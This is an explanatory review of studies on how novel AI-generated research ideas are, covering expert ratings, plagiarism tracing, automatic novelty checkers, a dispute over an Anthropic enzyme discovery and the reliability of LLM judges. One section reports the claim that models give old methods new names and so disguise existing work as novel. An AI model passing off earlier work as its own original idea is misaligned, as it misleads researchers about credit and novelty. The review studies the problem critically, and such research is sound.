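Both studies used ideas from a single 2024 model. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals from 14 newer and older models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. It also tested five research agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to draft and revise ideas, each running on two models. It did not include human proposals, so it can't show whether newer models have overtaken experts.

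Each task starts from a published paper. The systems receive the titles and abstracts of the works it cites, but not the paper itself, and propose a new method. A researcher in the field then compares two anonymous proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. On each, the researcher picks a winner, declares a tie or judges both bad. In total, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons.

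Chen and colleagues turned the votes into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If two systems have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should beat the second with probability:

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

GPT-5.1 had the highest novelty rating, 1,209, and GPT-4o had 881. The formula gives GPT-5.1 an 87% chance of beating GPT-4o in a comparison on novelty, if a tie counts as half a win. The agent AI-Researcher came second with 1,203 when it ran on DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 1,082 by itself. The other four agents lowered DeepSeek's novelty rating. They included SciMON, which its designers had optimised for novelty, but the test's rules had disabled the agents' literature searches.

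Individual votes were again unreliable. When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on novelty 54.4% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59. This percentage can't be compared directly with the 2024 study's, although Chen and colleagues call the two levels of agreement comparable. The earlier test sorted ideas into two equal groups, so chance agreement was 50%, whereas here the experts could also choose a tie. The overall ranking was much more stable than the votes. When the researchers repeatedly dropped half of the experts, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original.

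Trials in biology and physics produced the same ranking of four systems, with GPT-5.1 first and GPT-4o last. Each trial had only four experts, who each made about 50 comparisons, again only between models.

### The effect of length

When two systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. After the researchers adjusted the ratings for length, the new rankings correlated with the originals at only 0.75 to 0.88. This adjustment changed the order of the systems far more than removing half of the experts did.

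This does not prove that the experts rewarded padding, because a longer proposal may contain a fuller method and a better experiment plan. The weakest systems often wrote something closer to an abstract. Adjusting for length removes some of the real advantage of fuller proposals along with any bias.

Length could also have affected the 2024 study, where the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, despite the shared template and rewriting. But the AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility and had no significant lead on expected effectiveness. If length were the main reason for the AI lead, they should have gained on most criteria, as longer proposals did in *Ideation Arena*. Reviewers could still have favored length mainly when rating novelty, since extra detail gives them more chances to notice something unfamiliar.

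### Whether experts separate novelty from general merit

In *Ideation Arena*, the systems' ratings on the five criteria had correlations above 0.95 with one another, so a system rated high on novelty was nearly always rated high on feasibility and overall quality too. Experts may form one general impression and repeat it for each criterion, or stronger models may really be better on all five.

Ratings of whole systems can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose system A beats system B in 70% of comparisons on novelty and 70% on feasibility. If the experts judge the two criteria independently, their two votes will favour the same system in 58% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they simply repeat their first vote, the figure will be 100%. The Elo ratings are the same in both cases. The question needs correlations between scores for individual proposals, which the two earlier studies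 provide:

| Correlation of novelty with | Proposals, 2024 | Finished papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Excitement | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Effectiveness | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Soundness | Not rated | 0.39 |
| Feasibility | −0.07 | Not rated |

Reviewers distinguished novelty from feasibility and partly from effectiveness, so their scores evidently reflected more than one overall impression. They distinguished novelty much less from excitement, which the form defined as likely impact on the field, and the two ratings shared about half of their variance.

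Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a very new idea has more chance of changing a field. But reviewers of proposals barely agreed about the same idea, while each reviewer's own scores for novelty and excitement were closely related. Much of the relationship must therefore come from individual reviewers' impressions rather than from features everyone could see in the proposal, perhaps because a reviewer who likes an idea finds it both exciting and new.

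Novelty ratings correlated slightly less with effectiveness for finished papers than for proposals. The correlation should have been higher for papers if disappointing results had been the main influence on the second panel's novelty ratings. The results may still have lowered some ratings, but they were not the main thing reviewers considered when scoring novelty.

### What a rating shows without a literature search

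An expert who rates an idea's novelty from memory compares it with what they have read. The rating can show whether the idea is likely to seem fresh to people in the field, which matters to anyone who wants to interest colleagues or get past a first round of peer review. But it can't show that nobody has published the idea, which may be new to the reviewer without being, in Boden's terms, historically new.

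The experts in *Ideation Arena* had to rely on memory and the abstracts provided, because the rules forbade them to consult other papers or the web. One check suggests that experts working this way can overlook a proposal's similarity to published work. The researchers used embeddings to measure how closely each proposal resembled the published paper behind its task. A proposal that reproduced this paper would not be new, but systems whose proposals were closer to it did not receive noticeably lower novelty ratings (a rank correlation of −0.08). With only 24 systems, the check could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared systems' averages, so it can't show how experts rated any individual proposal that copied the paper.

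The 2024 study was better protected, because its form encouraged reviewers to search online. In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not novel. But they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, in which they also had to give five scores and write reasons for each, which left little time for a thorough search. Other researchers later traced some of the showcased AI proposals to earlier work.

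Averaging the scores also weakens the effect of one reviewer finding similar earlier work. Suppose two reviewers find nothing similar and give an idea 7 for novelty, while a third finds a nearly identical paper and gives it 2. The average is 5.3, which is above the human ideas' average of 4.84, although the third reviewer has shown that the idea isn't new. The closest earlier paper that any reviewer finds is better evidence of whether an idea is new than the average score.

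Unfamiliar names may make earlier work harder to find. The AI idea "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" gives a reviewer fewer obvious search terms than the human idea "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context". The program that standardised the proposals' style was instructed not to rename methods, so reviewers saw the original names. Replacing these names with plain descriptions and asking a new panel to rate the same ideas would show how much of the AI lead came from the names.

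## Tracing research ideas back to earlier work

Reviewers in Si and colleagues' 2024 study spent about half an hour on each proposal and rated how new it seemed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told experts to assume that a document was copied and to look for the papers it came from.

In their replies to peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compare this with looking for bugs in software. A programmer who expects bugs finds more of them, and other people can then confirm each one. Readers can likewise check a named source by reading it next to the proposal, but they have no similar way to check a novelty rating of 6.

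### Fifty documents and their sources

Thirteen experts examined 50 documents written by language models. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' published code, three on each of 12 topics in natural language processing. Four more were example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were showcase papers from The AI Scientist, a system that automates research and writes up the results. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document. They could count a paper as earlier work only if it was available by April 2024, the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the proposals.

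They scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. For scores of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score to reflect the reply. The last column shows how many documents have a score based on such a reply.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Score settled with source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
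| 4 | Much of the method is a mixture of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to some methods, but no exact match | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including six more cases in which the researchers could not reach the source authors raises the figure to 36%. One of the four proposals that Si and colleagues showcased scored a 5, and another scored a 4.

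The table implies that the experts first gave a 4 or 5 to 24 documents. Source authors replied about 18 of these and agreed that 12 deserved such a score. If the authors who didn't reply had agreed equally often, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%, so the 36% figure is probably a little high. Because the sample is small, the confirmed rate (12 of 50) has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 14% to 37%.

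### A "resonance graph" and its source

One of Si and colleagues' showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched it with a method that Zhen Lin and colleagues had published in 2023. Both methods have the model answer the same question several times and use agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence.

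| Step | Earlier method | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect several answers to a question | Collect several attempts at a solution |
| 2 | Score the similarity of each pair | Score how well each pair supports each other |
| 3 | Enter the scores in a weighted adjacency matrix | Build a "resonance graph" from the scores |
| 4 | Estimate uncertainty from how closely the answers are connected | Estimate uncertainty from how closely the attempts are connected |

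A weighted adjacency matrix is a grid that lists the strength of the link between each pair of items. Suppose two of three answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. The matrix lists these numbers in rows and columns, while a graph shows the same numbers as three points joined by one strong line and two weak ones. The third step of the proposal therefore renames the third step of the earlier method.

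The proposal does differ in some details, such as varying the prompts used to get the attempts. An expert has to decide whether such changes amount to a new method, and two experts could reasonably disagree.

In his slides *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*, Pruthi uses the renamed matrix as evidence that models "learn to disguise existing work as novel". The example shows that the model gave an old technique a new name, but not why. A model that is asked for novel ideas may produce novel names without any tendency to hide a source. Either way, someone who searches for "resonance graph" is unlikely to find the earlier paper.

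### Why the automatic check removed so little

Si and colleagues' program had already checked its proposals against the literature, in three steps:

1. The model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and uses the results of each search to write the next query. It stops after 100 papers or ten rounds.
2. It scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
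3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn, and the program discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

The check removed about 1% of the proposals. If 24% of the rest were copies, then about 25 of every 100 initial proposals were copies, and the check caught at most one of them. This estimate is rough because the 24% also covers ten papers from another system.

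A copied idea can pass as original if the search misses its source or the comparison fails to recognise the match. To find out which step was at fault, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 disguised copies, each of one published paper. They used GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to plagiarise. They then asked GPT-4o and Claude to identify the copies under three conditions: with the source paper supplied, from memory alone, and with a Semantic Scholar search limited to 50 papers and five rounds.

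Neither model was accurate enough unless the researchers supplied the source, so the main weakness was in finding it. These copies should have been easier to catch than the real proposals, because each drew on a single paper and GPT-4o was not told to add anything new.

Gupta and Pruthi tried two other tools on 36 of the copies, and both were also inadequate. OpenScholar searches 45 million papers by meaning as well as by keyword. Turnitin, which many universities use to check student essays, looks for matching text, so it finds little in a thorough paraphrase.

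*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes another automatic checker. It also treats the search as a central difficulty, because an idea could match any of hundreds of millions of papers. The other difficulty it names is that people define novelty differently, so its checker shows the model examples that experts have labelled "novel" or "not novel".

### Checks that reject too much

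A check can also wrongly reject new ideas. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested for both errors. They took 95 recent machine-learning papers and had a model disguise each one in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete reorganisation with a different theoretical starting point. Each check compared each of the 380 resulting proposals with a small pool of papers that included its source. The researchers then removed the source and reran the checks, and the proposals should have passed because the pool no longer contained a match.

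They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas that should have passed because the pool contained none of their contributions and researchers later published at least one. A language model decided which ideas met these two conditions. The table shows how many proposals some of the checks rejected.

| Check | Disguised papers, source in pool | Disguised papers, source removed | Ideas published later |
|---|---|---|---|
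| Si and colleagues | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 4% |
| ScholarEval | 0 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' check identified the correct source for 379 of the 380 disguised papers, but it also rejected nearly everything else. In the original study, it had rejected about 1% of proposals. Liu and colleagues ran it on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and replaced its open search with a pool of closely related papers. Either change could have made it stricter, so the check's rejection rate with one model and one set of papers is a poor guide to its rate with others.

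ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own tool, splits a proposal into one to four claims and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and the program converts the ratings to values *e*ᵢ between 0 and 1, sorted from highest to lowest. With *k* earlier claims:

claim novelty = 1 − Σ 0.5^(*i*−1) × *e*ᵢ / Σ 0.5^(*i*−1), with *i* from 1 to *k*

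If the three best matches have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the claim's novelty is 1 − 1.25/1.75, or 0.29. The formula overstates the novelty of a claim with a single exact precedent. If one paper covers the claim completely and nine others are unrelated, its novelty is still 0.5. The final verdict avoids this problem because a stronger model reads the list of matches. Without that model, the tool caught 349 of the disguised papers instead of 367.

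These results are encouraging for ClaimNov and CoI-Agent, which performed about equally well once the researchers accounted for related test items. But the pools for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers, and in the first test they always included the source. Nobody has shown that either check would do as well if it first had to find the source among millions of papers, the step at which Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed.

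### Whether people copy as often

Gupta and Pruthi's experts did not examine any human-written proposals, so the study can't show that models copy more than people do. After a peer reviewer objected, the researchers substituted a comparison based on old peer reviews, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract complaints about copying from reviews of papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Depending on the conference, 0.8% to 6.3% of papers had a complaint that would score 4 or 5 on the same scale.

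This comparison probably understates copying by people, because the conference reviewers were not told to look for it. Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss copied ideas unless they are told to search. A fair test would mix human and AI proposals, hide their origin, and give them all to experts with the same instructions.

The choice of experts and documents could also have raised the rate. Gupta and Pruthi recruited experts through their professional networks. Each expert chose three of five fresh proposals to examine, and may have preferred those that resembled papers they knew. Only one expert scored each of these proposals. Gupta was one of the 13 experts. In an early trial, he gave a 4 or 5 to six of the ten showcased documents he read. These scores count towards the final result after adjustment by the source authors, so up to half of the 12 confirmed cases could have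 come from him.

Source authors lowered the experts' score by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in 22%, although they might be expected to exaggerate because a confirmed copy flatters their work. Their replies make the confirmed cases more credible, but also show that a single expert's score is unreliable. The experts could also have missed copies, since failing to find a source doesn't show that none exists.

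### When borrowing counts as plagiarism

A score of 5 is strong evidence that an idea isn't new. A score of 4 is harder to interpret because researchers often combine two or three earlier methods, and the combination may be new. The main fault in such a proposal may be that it doesn't credit its sources. The study's most reliable figure on novelty is therefore the 14% of documents with a confirmed score of 5.

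The same distinction matters for automatic checks. Liu and colleagues inserted one earlier paper's contribution into each of 100 otherwise new proposals. ClaimNov passed 91 of them and CoI-Agent passed 76, while Si and colleagues' check rejected all 100. A researcher would usually keep such a proposal and add the missing citation.

People also disagree about whether plagiarism requires intent. One of Gupta and Pruthi's peer reviewers considered it acceptable for a person to forget or reinvent earlier work, but not to take it without credit. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) instead defines "automated plagiarism" as misattribution that arises from how models generate text, regardless of what the researcher intended, so a scientist can plagiarize in good faith by publishing a model's unattributed idea.

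A close match with earlier work doesn't show whether the model copied the idea or reached it independently. If it did copy, the source may have been in its training data or among the papers the pipeline retrieved, although the prompt instructed the model not to copy those papers.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

These questions became public in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study. An agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to one of these genes, an arrangement that resembles the CRISPR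 system used in gene editing. Anthropic called the system ART and said its function was still unknown.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a 2023 patent filing. His group had not published its main findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude. He had also told Claude about an analysis of the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used.

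Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that the company also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company claims novelty for the repeating DNA beside the gene and its link to the enzyme. Mestre says his group had found this more than a year earlier.

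The evidence that some scientists already knew about the system is fairly strong. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting Mestre's research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he and others had known about these systems for years. But even a perfect search of published papers would have missed the unpublished findings.

The evidence that Claude used Mestre's work is much weaker. He points to the similarity of the analyses and doubts that agents could have found such a rare system so quickly, but he accepts that it could be a coincidence because researchers in the field use similar methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes independent discovery more plausible. The Irish Times also mentions a similar dispute over a mathematics result announced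 by OpenAI. A leading mathematician had been using the company's models to work on the same problem.

Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts it gave the agents. Publishing them, along with the agents' full logs, would let outsiders check whether each step followed from the databases. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his findings. If that model found the system, that would show that Claude did not need his work. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

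## Language models as judges of novelty

Researchers who want to score thousands of ideas often use an LLM judge because expert judgement is too slow. Many programs that generate research ideas also use an LLM judge to choose which candidates to keep.

### Rating one idea or choosing between two

In pointwise judging, the model reads one idea and either rates its novelty on a scale or labels it novel or not novel. In pairwise judging, it reads two ideas and picks the more novel one.

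A pointwise verdict depends on the judge's threshold for novelty. Two judges could rank ten ideas in the same order and still disagree about five of them, if one calls the top three novel and the other the top eight. Pairwise judging avoids this problem, but it can't show whether either idea is new, and models may also favour an idea because it comes first or second. Careful researchers ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

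The judge also needs a reference set of earlier work to compare the idea with. If the prompt contains only the idea, the model has to rely on what it retained from its training text, which nobody can inspect and which leaves out work published after the cutoff date. Researchers can instead search for related papers and add their abstracts to the prompt. This makes the reference set visible, but the verdict then depends on whether the search found the right papers.

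### A test with labels from peer reviews

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter, using ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

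A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. Papers in the low-novelty group met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 low-novelty ones. The judges read only the abstracts, without any experimental results.

These labels don't isolate novelty, because reviewers' overall ratings also reflect how good a paper is. A judge could get many pairs right just by choosing the stronger paper.

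For a second test, the researchers kept the novel papers and replaced the others with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model only the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea in a single attempt, without access to the literature.

The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The standard prompt included a detailed definition of novelty and an instruction not to credit trivial combinations of known methods. The judges could reason at length but were given no related papers. Each judged every pair six times, three times in each order. The researchers then changed one setting at a time.

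### The assumption that generated ideas are less novel

Nobody had reviewed the generated ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the human idea in its pair. They considered this assumption safe because the human ideas came from highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer disputed, while the generated ideas came from one quick attempt by an older model.

To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. The sample included all 21 pairs in this test that Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge, had not judged correctly. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The professor rejected one proposal, about causal links between sound and video, as a shallow mixture of old techniques and pointed to a 2019 paper.

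The check is reassuring because it focused on the pairs where the assumption was most likely to fail. But only one person did it, spending about ten minutes on each pair, and they may have recognised the generated abstracts by their style.

The assumption affects how accurate the judges appear, but not how stable they are. If the same judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair under two different prompts, one verdict must be wrong, whichever idea is more novel.

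### The effect of one sentence

The largest changes came from two short, nearly identical prompts. The first tells the judge that reviewers for a top conference found one idea novel and the other not, and asks which was the novel one. The second leaves out the reviewers and just asks which idea is novel. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the human idea over the generated one, counting ties as failures. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy and tie rates.

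| Judge | Standard prompt | With the reviewers | Without the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63 | 92 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86 | 100 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63 | 79 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 82 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78 | 94 | 41 |

GPT-5.4's verdict on 86 of the 154 pairs (56%) depended on whether the prompt mentioned reviewers. It was the most affected judge, though the other judges' accuracy also differed by 6 to 34 points between the two prompts. When the prompt didn't mention reviewers, GPT-5.4 chose the generated idea in 76 pairs and the human idea in 63, and it tied on 15. This is close to guessing, not a firm preference for generated ideas.

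The sentence about reviewers may have helped the judges by implying that one of the ideas comes from a successful conference paper, which lets a judge look for the real paper instead of judging which idea is newer. The results fit this explanation. Compared with the standard prompt, the version with reviewers raised accuracy by 6 to 29 points when one of the two ideas was generated, but changed it by only −4 to +3 points when both came from real papers. Opus 4.6's perfect score may therefore reflect an ability to recognise conference papers rather than judge novelty.

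Sternlicht and colleagues tried to rule out clues from writing style by rewriting every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The prompts still had similar effects, so wording alone doesn't explain them. But real papers may be more specific than generated ideas, and rewriting would not remove that difference.

The same prompt change could help one judge and harm another. When the researchers removed safeguards from the pointwise prompt, including the warning about trivial combinations, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 score on human papers rose by 10 points and Opus 4.6's fell by 7. Macro-F1 here averages how well a judge identifies the novel ideas and how well it identifies the others.

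Unstable verdicts can also change which of two idea generators appears better. The researchers had the judges compare ideas from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt with reviewers. The GPT judges were steadier. Changing the prompt altered 13% to 25% of their individual verdicts, but most of these changes cancelled out, and neither generator's share of wins moved by more than about 7 percentage points. An average over many verdicts can be more reliable than any single verdict, as it was for the human reviewers in Si and colleagues' study.

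### Related papers and longer reasoning

Giving the judges five related abstracts for each idea raised accuracy on the pairs with generated ideas by 16 points for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 4.5, but the other four judges did not improve. Longer reasoning also helped little, since switching from high to low reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it.

To see how related papers could mislead GPT-5.4, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which adding them to the prompt changed a correct pointwise verdict to a wrong one. In one case, a human-written paper combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, and its reviewers had praised the combination. GPT-5.4 also called the paper novel when it saw no related papers, but dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two measures when the prompt included a separate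 paper on each.

The opposite error occurred with ChemoSense, a generated proposal for representing taste and smell by linking them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rejected it as a broad combination of known components. Once given five related papers, the model rated it novel because none of them covered the whole combination. By that standard, almost any proposal with enough parts would pass. The prompt may have contributed to the mistake, since it defined novelty relative to the papers provided.

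Better search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78, which was 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. The researchers also tested two purpose-built novelty checkers, one from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* and one from a newer version of The AI Scientist. Their cheapest ordinary prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points.

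The study may underestimate how much search helps the judges. To keep early copies of the submissions out of the results, every search excluded papers published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the conference deadline. Reviewers had no such restriction, so they could dispute a paper's novelty based on work that the searches excluded.

### Familiar reasons, inaccurate scores

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, set a harder task, asking the judge to rate each idea's novelty on a five-point scale. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for novelty. The researchers dropped papers on which the reviewers' scores differed by more than one point, averaged the remaining scores and converted them to the five-point scale. Seven models then judged the 277 ideas in the test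 set. For each idea, the models were given an average of 25 abstracts of papers that the original authors had cited.

The models' reasons resembled those of the reviewers. On the benchmark's measure of how many of the reviewers' points a model recovered, GPT-5 scored 90% for points about what was already known and 86% for points about what was new. But the measure favours long answers, because it divides the number of the model's arguments that have support in the reviewers' comments by the number of arguments the reviewers made, and caps the result at 100%. If the reviewers made two points, a model could score 100% by stating one of them in two different ways.

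The models' scores were inaccurate. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. Picking a number from 1 to 5 at random would average about 18.5, given how the correct scores are distributed. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while answering "3" every time would have been off by only 0.86. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s, and none correctly identified any idea whose correct score was 1.

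The models may still have some ability to judge novelty despite these results. A judge that ranked every idea correctly but rated each one a point too high would also do badly on both measures, and none of the benchmark's nine measures would detect the correct ranking. The reference scores are also imperfect. The review forms asked about "novelty and significance" together, so reviewers could give a low score to a highly unusual idea that they considered unimportant.

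### Research questions that impress only the judges

A judge of a full proposal may confuse its novelty with the quality of its method. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) avoided this by comparing only research questions. Its dataset, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers, using each paper's contributions and the earlier work that inspired it. Six models read that earlier work and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

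Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question in each set as more original, on average, than the questions from real papers. Gemini's averages were 2.67 and 1.90, and DeepSeek's were 2.91 and 2.17. Two human experts then compared the questions in 50 cases, without knowing their source, and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows whose question each evaluator considered less obvious.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | The paper's question | Tie |
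|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from a paper. If a judge assigned scores at random and never gave ties, a generated question would win in five cases out of six, or 83%, about the same as Gemini's rate. Picking the best of five can't explain the experts' preference for the papers' questions, since any effect would favor GPT-5.5. Expert 1's preference is clear, but Expert 2's margin of 28 cases to 19 could easily be due to chance.

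The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and proposed only a small change to one background paper. Embeddings did not detect this, because the papers' questions were closer in meaning to the background papers than the generated ones were. Sinhahajari and colleagues had more success when they asked Gemini directly to score, from 0 to 3, how closely each question was tied to its sources. The papers' questions averaged 0.47, while each model's least narrow question averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. Gemini could therefore detect the narrowness, even though it did not penalise it when the prompt asked only about novelty.

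### Stories and the preference for AI text

A judge might simply prefer text that resembles a language model's writing. That can't be the whole explanation for RQ-Bench, because Gemini had also worded the questions attributed to the papers. The evidence is stronger for short stories. Tutone and colleagues took their human stories from a Reddit forum and their AI stories from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 readers and one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. These are four of the averages:

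| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers did not rate the two groups significantly differently on any of these qualities. They preferred the AI stories only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. The bias is clearest in the novelty scores, where the gap between the two groups was 0.70 for the judge and 0.15 for the readers. On creativity, the judge gave the human stories 4.90, so the AI stories could hardly score higher.

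The judge gave nearly every story a 5, so its ratings can't be used to rank them. Among the human-written stories, its creativity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the readers' ratings, and its surprise ratings had a rank correlation of 0.01.

The instructions may have inflated the judge's scores. They defined a 5 as clear and strong evidence of a quality, while the readers' scale went from poor to excellent. A competent story may show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. The readers' averages were also imprecise, with only 2.2 ratings per story, so even a good judge would not have matched them closely.

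Automatic formulas did no better than the judge. Most of their correlations with the readers' ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest, 0.29, was between ratings of elaboration and a measure of repeated sentence structure.

Predictability could explain the preference for AI text. Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable each story was to Llama, and Llama tended to rate the more predictable stories as more original and more novel, although a novelty score should fall as predictability rises. If one model's writing is also fairly predictable to another model, Llama would favour AI stories even if it couldn't tell which stories were written by AI.

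The bias was found in a single judge that was already old when the study appeared, and it does not extend to every task. In Sternlicht and colleagues' pointwise test, the judges did about as well or better when the low-novelty ideas were AI-generated than when people had written them. Opus 4.6's macro-F1 rose from 80.5 to 88.9. A strong bias towards AI text should have lowered the judges' scores.

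### Where judges do better

Some results are much more favourable to LLM judges. With the standard prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues' six judges picked the right paper in 74% to 84% of the pairs drawn entirely from real submissions. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen and colleagues tested 14 judges against experts' votes on the overall quality of research proposals. The best judge matched the experts 73% of the time, but most matched them less than 70% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues found that an LLM judge agreed with expert writers about novelty more closely than an n-gram score did.

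Judges' accuracy seems to depend on how much the items differ. Sternlicht and colleagues' human-written papers came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings, so the judges had only to separate very good submissions from very weak ones. RINoBench also includes the papers in between and requires an exact score. Comparing two good idea generators is more like RINoBench's task, and a judge's success on extreme cases is weak evidence that it can make such comparisons.

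Whether the evidence is in the text also matters. A model trained on a lot of fiction can recognise a stale metaphor from the sentence alone, but to recognise a stale research idea, it may need a specific paper that is missing from both its memory and its prompt. The baseline in Saakyan and colleagues' comparison was also weak, since an n-gram score ignores meaning.

Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a judge with several reasonable prompts on the kind of output it will score. A judge whose accuracy holds across prompts on human papers may still lose accuracy on generated ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the reviewers from the prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 7 points on pairs of human papers and by 53 points on pairs with a generated idea. Such errors also affect training when developers use a judge's scores as a reward.

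### Later citations as a yardstick

Citations provide a standard that doesn't depend on a prompt or a small panel. A researcher could have a judge rate new papers, then check years later whether other scientists cited the highest-rated ones most often. Citation counts are free to collect and reflect the decisions of many people.

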